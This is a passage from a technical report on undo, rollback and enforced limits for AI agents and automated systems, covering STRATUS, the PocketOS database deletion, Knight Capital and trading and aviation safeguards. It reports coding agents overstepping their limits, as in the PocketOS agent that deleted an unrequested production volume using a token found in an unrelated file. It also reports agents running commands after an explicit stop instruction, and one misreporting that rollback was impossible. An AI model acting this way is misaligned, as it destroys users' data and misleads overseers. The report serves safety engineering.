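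SREGym also includes metastable failures, in which a service stays broken after the trigger has gone. In one problem, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retry up to 30 times. A short burst of processor load makes requests time out, and the retries create enough traffic to keep the service overloaded after the burst ends.

Rollback alone does not fix failures like this. If an agent's own change sets off such a storm, undoing the change removes the trigger but does not stop the storm, so the service stays down even though every setting is back to its old value.

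### When the severity score is wrong

The no-regression rule's reliability depends on how severity is measured. Chen and colleagues require the weights to be positive but don't say how to choose them. If all three weights are 1, an agent that clears four alerts while making three machines unhealthy lowers the severity by one, so the rule allows the change.

Some harm doesn't appear in the score. Suppose an alert warns that too many bookings are waiting for processing, and the agent deletes them from the queue. The alert clears and the severity falls, but the customers have lost their bookings. Even if STRATUS has saved a copy of the queue, nothing prompts the undo agent to restore it.

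Combining several checks helps catch faults that a single check can miss. In one AIOpsLab problem, a program was running the wrong file, so 115 of 117 test requests failed even though every pod looked healthy. STRATUS caught the fault because it sent test requests as well as checking the pods.

The timing of the check also matters. In the hotel run, several pods were still failing right after the correct changes and needed a few minutes to recover, so an immediate check could have triggered a rollback of a working repair. But checking later leaves a bad repair in place for longer.

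### Actions without an inverse

The rule also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by how far this is possible:

| Class | What undo can achieve | In a cloud service | In a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | There is nothing to undo | Reading a log | Looking up a price |
| Reversible | An inverse action restores the old state exactly | Changing the number of copies of a program | Putting an item in an online basket |
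| Compensable | A further action makes the result acceptable, at a cost | Emailing customers that the service is back when it isn't | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing helps, or the cost is prohibitive | Deleting the only copy of a database | Making a payment that has settled |

(Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" only for actions that change nothing, which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

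Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action, no planner or model can avoid the burden of undoing it; avoiding that burden requires different tools. STRATUS's backup volume, for example, turns an irreversible deletion into a reversible move. For effects outside the company, such as the email, the best remedy is compensation.

The same command can fall into different classes. Deleting a pod is usually harmless because Kubernetes creates a new one, but the deletion is irreversible if the pod held data that existed nowhere else. A fixed list of safe commands will therefore be wrong in some cases.

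Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. If six of eight tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75, and they conclude that at least a quarter of the actions in a run should be hard or impossible to undo. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, but in SREGym, 60% to 72% of tool calls only read the cluster's state. The ratio is therefore better treated as a description of the tools than as a forecast of the agent's actions.

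STRATUS undoes a whole failed attempt, even if only the last command was wrong. Zhai and colleagues studied a more selective method for when users change their instructions partway through a job. The agent goes back only to the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. In tests with simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting over, which discarded 14.6 times as many steps. Selective undo is harder after a failed repair, because the agent often doesn't know which action was wrong.

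### When someone else changes the system

STRATUS's rule against making changes at the same time applies only to its own agents. Suppose an agent records that the booking program has three copies and changes the number to four. An engineer then raises it to ten to handle a rush of customers. If the agent's repair fails, undo restores three copies, which can't handle the rush, and the service goes down. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes nobody else is making changes.

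As a simple precaution, the agent can check the current setting before undoing its change. If the number of copies is still four, the agent can restore three. If it is anything else, somebody has intervened, and the agent should leave the setting alone and ask.

Outside changes can also distort the severity check. If a second machine fails during a good repair, the severity may rise and cause the undo agent to remove the fix. If traffic drops at midnight, the severity may fall and make a useless repair appear to have worked.

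Coding agents have had problems with both missing locks and incomplete records. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of the coding agent Aider who undid a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted changes, meaning those not yet recorded in the project's history. In another tool, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

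Hapuarachchi collected 128 public reports of people using recovery functions in real work with agents. Only 19 described a full recovery. One in 15 reports of undo or rollback described a full recovery, as did one in 27 reports of resuming from a saved point. Most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, where few people write to say that undo worked, so these figures are not failure rates. Language models also sorted the reports first, and Hapuarachchi then checked the results. Still, the reports show failures that benchmarks with a single agent and no other users would miss.

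Research on agents has paid little attention to rollback. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They found far more work on storing and retrieving that information than on repairing it, and they call rollback the rarest capability. They say their collection maps the field but is not a complete count.

### Testing the undo function

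An undo function is software that runs when something has already gone wrong, so it needs fault tests of its own. The assumptions above suggest what to try:

| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Runs one permitted command, then undo | Every setting and stored record matches the original, not just the severity score |
| Changes the same setting several times, then runs undo | The first value comes back |
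| Interrupts a command halfway | Undo removes the half-finished change |
| Crashes undo after each of its steps and restarts it | Undo finishes without skipping or repeating anything |
| Changes a setting by hand before undo runs | Undo keeps the manual change, or stops and asks |
| Makes a harmful change that sets off no alert | The health check notices it |

Agent benchmarks already include some of these tests. *Skill2Env* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks, includes tasks where an operation stops partway and must be rolled back, and tasks where a repair can break something that used to work.

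Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, run each task twice with the same random seed, once with a fault and once without. They then calculate

P(success with the fault, given success without it)

The tests check both the final state and the history of what the agent did to outside systems, because the final state can be correct even if the agent sent a payment or message twice. Agents running on two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when no fault occurred. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do.

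One recovery method kept a journal of the agent's actions, but could not look up the state of the outside system and had no inverse actions. It recovered in 43.9% of cases, hardly better than the 42.8% for retrying alone. A stack of recorded actions like the one in STRATUS is useful only if the software can also find out what happened and reverse it.

Sah and colleagues list five points at which a fault can occur, including during the undo, but report tests only for faults before, during and just after the original change. Testing faults during the undo matters because a half-finished undo can leave the service in a state that is neither the old one nor the new one.

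One pass through the table is weak evidence that the undo works. If a repair has 20 changes and the tester crashes the undo once after each, 20 successes rule out only failure rates above about 14%, even if the trials are independent. The tester should also time the undo with as much data and traffic as the real service has, because an undo that takes ten minutes can't prevent harm that becomes permanent after five.

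## A production database deleted in nine seconds: PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on, with a single request to the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS is a small company, and car-rental businesses use its software for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was not restricted, as STRATUS is, to commands that it could undo.

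The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them.
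2. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the disk space that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a delete request with the token and the volume's ID. Railway's software carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
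5. The volume contained the production database, and the company lost access to the volume's backups too.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. The newest backup he could use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their reservations.

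Neither Crane nor Railway explains how the agent got the ID of a production volume while working on a staging task. Staging and production may have shared a volume, or the agent may have picked the wrong volume from a list. Separate volumes would prevent only the first mistake.

### Where the accounts conflict

Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, which matches what Crane posted before Railway had recovered anything. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), says the customer has "all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) more cautiously describes the recovery as "apparently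 in full". So Crane has confirmed the recovery, but the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway.

The 30 hours often reported as the length of the outage is the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. The two figures are compatible because they are measured from different moments.

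Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by environment, resource or operation. But a version of Railway's *Public API Reference* from before the incident describes project tokens that work in only one environment. Abdelwahab lists these and other narrower options, and says Crane's token was the broadest kind, with access to everything in his account. He also concedes that Railway's token screen did not make the choice obvious.

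Crane seems to be right about operations. Neither source describes a token that can change domains but can't delete volumes. A token for managing the live service's domains would have needed access to the production environment, so even a project token could probably have deleted the database. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, but it would not have done the job Crane needed it for.

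Crane says that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says that deleting the volume also made its backups appear unavailable, but that Railway's separate disaster copies survived at another site. On either account, a customer who lost the volume could not restore its backups without Railway's help. Railway had documented before the incident that wiping a volume deletes its backups. About a year earlier, a customer, tlonny, had asked how to prevent this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

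### Four causes and how to test for them

The agent's decision to delete the volume was only one of four causes. PocketOS could have tested for each one without risking real data:

| Cause | Test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed | Give it a staging task with a wrong credential, and leave a harmless decoy token in an unrelated file | Whether it asks for help or tries to use the token |
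| The token had too much access | Use the domain token to delete an empty volume in a throwaway project | Whether Railway accepts the request |
| The API asked for no confirmation and offered no undo | Delete a volume of dummy data through the API, then try to get it back | Whether anything delays or reverses the deletion |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Back up a dummy volume, delete it and try to restore the backup | Whether the backup is still available |

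The last three tests need only one attempt each, because the software should respond the same way every time. The test of the agent needs many more attempts, and even 300 without a failure would not rule out a rare mistake.

Fixing any of the last three causes would have limited the damage even if the agent had made the same guess. With a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion, for example, Crane's ten-minute response would have been fast enough.

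### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated the principles it was given. Crane presents this as an admission on the record. But a language model answers such a question by generating a plausible explanation from the conversation so far. The explanation may be accurate, but it is not a record of what led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution about details that the chatbot supplied.

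Part of the confession can be checked against a log of the agent's tool calls, which would show whether it read Railway's documentation or looked up the volume's environment before deleting the volume. The log can't confirm that the agent "guessed" that the deletion would stay within staging. To find out what influenced the decision, a tester could replay the run with one detail changed, as Mazumder and Lia do in AgentCheck. If the agent stops when the volume's name includes "production", for instance, missing information probably contributed to the deletion.

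A similar case from July 2025 shows that an agent's account can be misleading. The investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but it worked when he tried it.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

Crane says that both Cursor's instructions and his own project rules told the agent to avoid destructive actions. The Cursor rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive "git commands", which change a project's version history, unless the user asks for them. A delete request to a cloud provider is not a git command, so the agent had to infer that the rule's purpose also covered it. Better wording might have helped, but Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more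 commands.

Bounded autonomy puts the limit outside the model instead. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a language for writing such limits. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For PocketOS, a rule might have looked like this:

- Trigger: the agent is about to run a command.
- Check: the command contains a request to delete a volume.
- Enforce: stop the agent, or ask the user first.

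The software around the model applies the rule before the command runs. A rule can also trigger a fixed action, such as making a copy first, or require the model to examine its own plan. This self-check still depends on the model's judgement, so it is not an independent limit.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and the agent tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 lacked the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Excluding those 58, the detection rate is 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged about one in six harmless and let those run.

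The category closest to the PocketOS incident was "Delete sensitive files". The agent did not try to run any code in that category's 30 tasks, so the experiment did not test how well the rule for deletions works. The agent's restraint also offers little reassurance about cases like PocketOS, where the agent deleted data without being told to.

In a separate test with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task but modestly reduced completion of safe tasks, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a program took about 3 milliseconds. Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote them for the coding agent, the rules caught 87% of the risky programs, and some covered only the files and folders named in the examples. A rule written for file deletion could miss a web request that deletes a whole volume.

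A provider can limit deletions without having to recognise the agent's command. Railway's API receives the same delete request whether it comes from Cursor, a script or a person, so it can delay or refuse the request in every case. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. The dashboard had already offered this. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

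These changes close the route the agent took but leave another open. On 7 May a customer accidentally replaced a database volume. The reply in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, was that the 48-hour period applies to deleted volumes, and that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped the volume instead. A tester therefore has to try every operation that can destroy data, including those without "delete" in their names.

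The delay also helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. A company that closes for the weekend might not discover the loss until Monday. An alert should therefore go to somebody on duty, through a channel the agent can't control.

### Approval prompts

Another safeguard is to have a person approve each risky action. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor prompted anyone for approval before it ran the command. A prompt might not have helped anyway, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. A person who expected work on staging would have had no obvious reason to refuse.

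Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cited an earlier figure of 93%. These rates alone don't prove that people approve without looking, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous.

A test with commands known to be dangerous gives better evidence. According to a summary by the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that judges whether a command is safe to run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

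Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default for many users, so an independent replication would be valuable. The detection rates also don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. Still, people did poorly enough to cast doubt on any safeguard that consists of frequent prompts. The classifier isn't enough protection against irreversible actions either, since it let 116 dangerous commands through.

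Adding human review to the classifier would help little late in a session. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and a tired person catches 5% of those, about 10.5% still get through, assuming their mistakes are independent. Restricting the token or delaying deletion would help more, because neither depends on anyone recognising the danger.

Approval may work better when it is rare and concerns a larger decision. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some probably do so because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger, but the figure suggests that users read plans more closely than individual commands.

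For a production database, the confirmation prompt should state the environment, the service that uses the volume and what will happen to the backups. Crane suggests making the person type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. The confirmation has to be outside the agent's reach, because an agent could supply the word "DELETE" if the API only required it in the request. Testers can check the prompt by mixing a few requests to delete dummy production volumes into a normal working day and counting the approvals.

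### Restore drills

Where prevention fails, the company depends on its backups. A restore drill tests them by recovering the data from a backup before anybody needs it. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the database program Postgres, describes the procedure:

1. Export a copy of the database.
2. Create an empty practice database and load the copy into it.
3. Compare the number of rows in each table with production, and inspect some recent entries in the most important tables.
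4. Record how long the restore took and how old the copy was.

The two numbers in the last step are the recovery time, which is how long customers will have to wait, and the recovery point, which is how much recent work they will lose. With Railway's example schedule of one copy a day at 03:00, a deletion at 15:00 loses 12 hours of data, and the worst case is just under 24 hours. When Crane had to use his old backup, the recovery point was three months. A company with 200 bookings a day would lose 100 bookings in 12 hours and about 18,000 in three months.

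Railway's drill procedure loads the backup into a practice database on the same server. A successful drill shows that the file is readable, but not that it would survive if the original were deleted. The guide warns that after a volume or project is deleted, only exported copies stored elsewhere remain. It suggests keeping these in a separate Railway storage bucket or with another provider. Using another provider is safer against an incident like this one, because a token with access to the whole Railway account might also be able to delete the bucket.

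To test this, an engineer can set up a practice project with the same backup arrangement, delete it using the most powerful token an agent could find, and restore the data from whatever is left. Timing should start at the deletion, since finding the right person can take longer than restoring the data. Railway needed 30 minutes for its part, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible.

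### How common such deletions are

No reliable rate is available for deletions like this one. Public registers list the PocketOS case, for example on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page and in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), but they depend heavily on press coverage. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A deletion is unlikely to appear in either register if the company restores its database quickly and tells nobody.

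The registers therefore miss an unknown number of deletions and overrepresent the dramatic ones. They don't record how many agents work with access to production data without destroying any, so even a complete list of deletions would not give a failure rate. Individual entries can also be out of date. The OECD's entry, whose summary is AI-generated, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, both based on what Crane knew on the Saturday.

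A company can collect better figures about its own agents. If the provider's software logs every request to delete data, including those it refuses or delays, engineers can divide the number of unwanted requests by the number of agent sessions. This rate includes near misses that never reach the press and shows how often the company relies on its limits to prevent a loss.

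## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes of unintended trading

On 1 August 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital made unintended trades for 45 minutes while staff watched, unable to stop it. The PocketOS deletion, by contrast, was over before anyone could react. Knight's system was conventional trading software with fixed rules, not an agent built on a language model. This report includes the case because the failure and the rules governing such systems are well documented.

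The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the country's stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### How the old code came back

Knight's order router, SMARS, split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. An older function called Power Peg did this too, counting the shares traded and stopping once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when the parent order was complete. The fault had no effect for the next seven years.

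1. In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
2. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
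3. On 1 August, from about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
4. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recognised that the parent orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS.
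5. Staff looked for the cause while trading continued. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight tried to fix the problem with a rollback, which restored only part of the earlier state. The old code had been harmless as long as no order carried the flag, but Knight restored it on the servers while flagged orders were still coming in.

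SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight lost over $460 million.

### What a position limit would have capped

Over 45 minutes, Knight lost an average of

$460 million / 45 ≈ $10.2 million a minute,

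or about $170,000 a second. Its gross position, which adds the shares it owned to those it was short, reached $6.65 billion. That is an average growth of about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second.

Knight's unexplained trades collected in an internal account with a gross position limit of $2 million, but that limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. At the average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

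The table applies the exposure calculation from the first section to several limits. It assumes that the position grew at the average rate, an automatic block took one second to work, and Knight lost about 6.9% of its position, the same share as in the real event.

| Gross position limit | Time until the limit is reached | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.3 million |
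| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| No working limit | – | $460 million |

These estimates are rough, since trading was probably not steady. The estimated losses under a limit may well be too high, because a smaller position would have moved prices less. A $2 million limit might also have been too strict, because the account held positions from several sources and a block could have stopped legitimate trading. But even a $100 million limit would have prevented more than 98% of the loss.

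The limit also has to measure the right thing. A limit on order size would probably have missed the problem, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. The net position, which subtracts the short positions from the long ones, would have been only $350 million at the end. Knight's price limit kept orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. It also would not have caught smaller price moves.

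### Why the people watching could not stop it

Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened. Knight spent nearly all of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and what to do about it.

Their monitoring tool, PMON, made the diagnosis harder. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them from memory. It also lagged during heavy trading and then showed inaccurate figures. Since the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The 97 emails pointed to the right part of the software, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem, even after trading began.

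Staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS before looking for the cause. But Knight had no procedure for incidents like this, so staff had nothing to rehearse, and the SEC found that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting SMARS would also have interrupted its normal business, which was at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and this may have made staff hesitate. If the losses had built up at the average rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

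With an automatic limit, they would not have had to decide. Knight already had such a limit in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded a set profit and loss limit.

### Limits before an order reaches the market

The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main parts from July 2011, before Knight's unintended trading. The rule requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

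Brokers must review how well these controls work at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's reviews mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders ran before the orders reached SMARS, when they were still correct. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that neither he nor the eight senior employees who signed similar statements noticed.

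Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

A fault test could have exposed the gap. An engineer could make the router in a test copy of the system send each child order repeatedly and see whether anything blocks the extra orders. The US rule requires a review of effectiveness but does not prescribe this kind of test.

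### The EU's rules on testing trading algorithms

The EU has more detailed testing duties under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a binding regulation usually called RTS 6. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explained how it expects national supervisors to apply those duties in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

RTS 6 requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages they send, and the number of times a strategy can run before a person must re-enable it. ESMA calls the mandatory limits hard blocks. Traders may not override them, even with someone else's consent, or get around them by splitting an order. Any change to a hard block should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which warn traders at a lower threshold and which they may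 override.

ESMA expects firms to check the combined volume or value of child orders against the parent order to catch software loops. Knight's SMARS would have failed that check as soon as it sent more shares to market than the customer had ordered.

The main controls have different testing duties:

| Control | Who must test it | How | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-trade limits | The broker, with certification by its chief executive | A review of its trading activity and of how well the controls work | At least once a year |
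| EU pre-trade limits | The investment firm | Tests of whether the limits work as intended | Before use, after a major change to their software, and after an incident or market change that casts doubt on them |
| EU trading algorithms | The investment firm | Tests of the connection to the exchange, stress tests and scenario analysis | Before use and after every material change, with a self-assessment every year |
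| EU kill switch | The investment firm | A stress test with increased order flow | Every year |
| US market-wide trading halt | The exchanges and the firms they designate | Joint tests with simulated halts | At least once a year for designated firms |

In the stress test, systems must handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Testing SMARS alone might have missed the problem in 2012, because SMARS could send millions of orders without trouble. The same test on PMON could have shown that it fell behind when trading was heavy.

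ESMA defines a material change as anything that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Its examples include new thresholds, a different data provider and retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Under this definition, moving Power Peg's counter in 2005 would have required a new test, at least if Knight still considered Power Peg one of its algorithms.

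### Kill switches and trading pauses

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately withdraw any or all of its outstanding orders from any or all exchanges in an emergency (ESMA, 2017). The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

Cancelling outstanding orders would not have been enough at Knight, because much of the damage came from trades that had already gone through and Power Peg would have kept sending new orders. A useful test therefore has to check that new orders stop as well. It should include the people who would use the switch. A supervisor shows them an unexplained position above the limit and times how long they take to stop trading.

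Exchanges can also pause trading for everybody. Under a system US exchanges introduced in 2013, trading in a stock stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. A separate rule halts trading across the whole market when the S&P 500 falls sharply.

These pauses respond to price moves, so a firm's mistakes don't trigger them unless prices move enough. The SEC found that Knight accounted for more than half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. In many of the other stocks, Knight could build up a position without such a large move. Even if one stock had been paused, Power Peg could have kept trading the others.

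### The AI Act's general duties

The EU's AI Act is less specific. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to notice anomalies, override the system's output and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. Developers must test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance.

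Neither article sets a maximum intervention time or requires a cap on the size or rate of actions. The idea of a safe state is also hard to apply to trading. If Knight had stopped SMARS after 20 minutes, the firm would still have held about $3 billion of unwanted positions whose value could change at any moment.

These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Trading is not currently on the list, according to ESMA and the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, but the list is reviewed every year. For now, an AI system that trades in the EU therefore has to meet the specific duties of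 RTS 6, but not Articles 14 and 15.

### What a numerical limit adds to a stop button

If a firm relies on a stop button, its loss depends on how long someone takes to press it. A numerical limit lets the firm calculate its largest exposure before trading begins, and it works even if nobody understands the fault.

A limit is also easier to test than a stop button. After every software update, an automated test can submit an order that exceeds the limit by one dollar and check that the system rejects it. Testing a stop button properly means testing the people who would press it, and they may react faster when they expect a drill.

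The limit should not depend on the software it is meant to control. ESMA recommends writing hard blocks into the algorithm itself where possible, so that it cannot create an excessive order. Relying only on limits inside the algorithm is risky because a change to the program can disable them, as happened with Power Peg's counter. A second check just before orders leave the firm, where the SEC found Knight's controls lacking, would have kept working after that change.

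Firms still need a stop button for harm that nobody has quantified. A program that trades on a false news report might stay within its limits all day. A limit also leaves the firm with whatever position it has reached, and somebody has to decide how to unwind it. The next section covers aircraft, where an automatic system that takes over has to do more than stop, because an aircraft cannot halt in the air.

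### What regulators have said about AI agents that trade

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, added a section on generative AI trends to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warns that agents may act without human validation and exceed the user's intended authority, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The controls it suggests include monitoring what agents can access, logging what they do, defining when a person must be involved, and restricting their actions (Mayer Brown, 2025). Some firms are considering agents that devise trading strategies and execute the orders themselves, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

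The market access rule covers an agent's orders if they reach an exchange through a broker, because it applies to the broker's access, whatever software generates the orders. In the EU, ESMA expects firms to take account of trading signals from generative AI when they set their limits. The rules still apply to a firm that has a person approve each order if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity. A firm that buys its algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

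Public, Robinhood, Coinbase and SoFi all launched trading agents or similar tools for private investors between March and June 2026, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC to ask how it would oversee them. They raised the possibility that many agents trained on similar data could make the same trades at once. This would be a common-mode failure, and limits on each account would not prevent it, since every agent could stay within its own limit. The lawmakers also expressed concern about "the accountability of AI developers", as quoted in *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* (Jarvis, 2026).

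The products differ in how much they rely on the customer to step in. Finder's *What happens to your money* compares their published terms. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade and lets customers disconnect the agent at any time. Coinbase lets customers cap the agent's capital and the size of each trade. Robinhood's agents also trade from a separately funded account, so the deposit works as a rough cap if the agent can't borrow. Within that account, though, customers have to read a notification in time to disconnect the agent.

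Finder also describes a case where a notification would have come too late. In February 2026 a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which was not connected to any brokerage, tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but instead gave away everything it held, worth roughly $250,000 by the bot's own estimate. Its developer had told it to "make no mistakes". A cap on the size of each transfer would have limited the loss even if nobody noticed the error.

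Michael Selig, chair of the US derivatives regulator, has promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

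## Automatic takeover in aircraft: runtime assurance

Blocking new orders can limit a trading firm's losses, but blocking commands doesn't pull an aircraft out of a dive. Engineers therefore add a second controller that takes over and flies the aircraft out of danger. They call this runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four parts:

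- The primary controller does the normal flying. It can be a person, a neural network or complicated software that nobody has fully verified.
- The monitor watches the aircraft's state and checks whether it is about to become unsafe.
- The backup controller can do little more than bring the aircraft back to safety, so engineers can verify it thoroughly.
- The switch decides which controller's command the aircraft carries out.

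Testing the primary controller alone would take far too long. In commercial aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" if its chance is one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three from the first section, showing this through testing would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years, and a software update could mean restarting the test. The monitor and backup are much simpler to verify, and they don't need to be verified again when the primary controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, because the backup is meant for rare emergencies.

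### The safe set and the switching condition

Let *x* be the state of the system, such as its position and speed. The constraint set *C*_A contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. Some of these states are unsafe because the system can no longer avoid breaking a rule. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall is in *C*_A because it has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time.

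The safe set *C*_S is smaller. It contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system out of trouble indefinitely:

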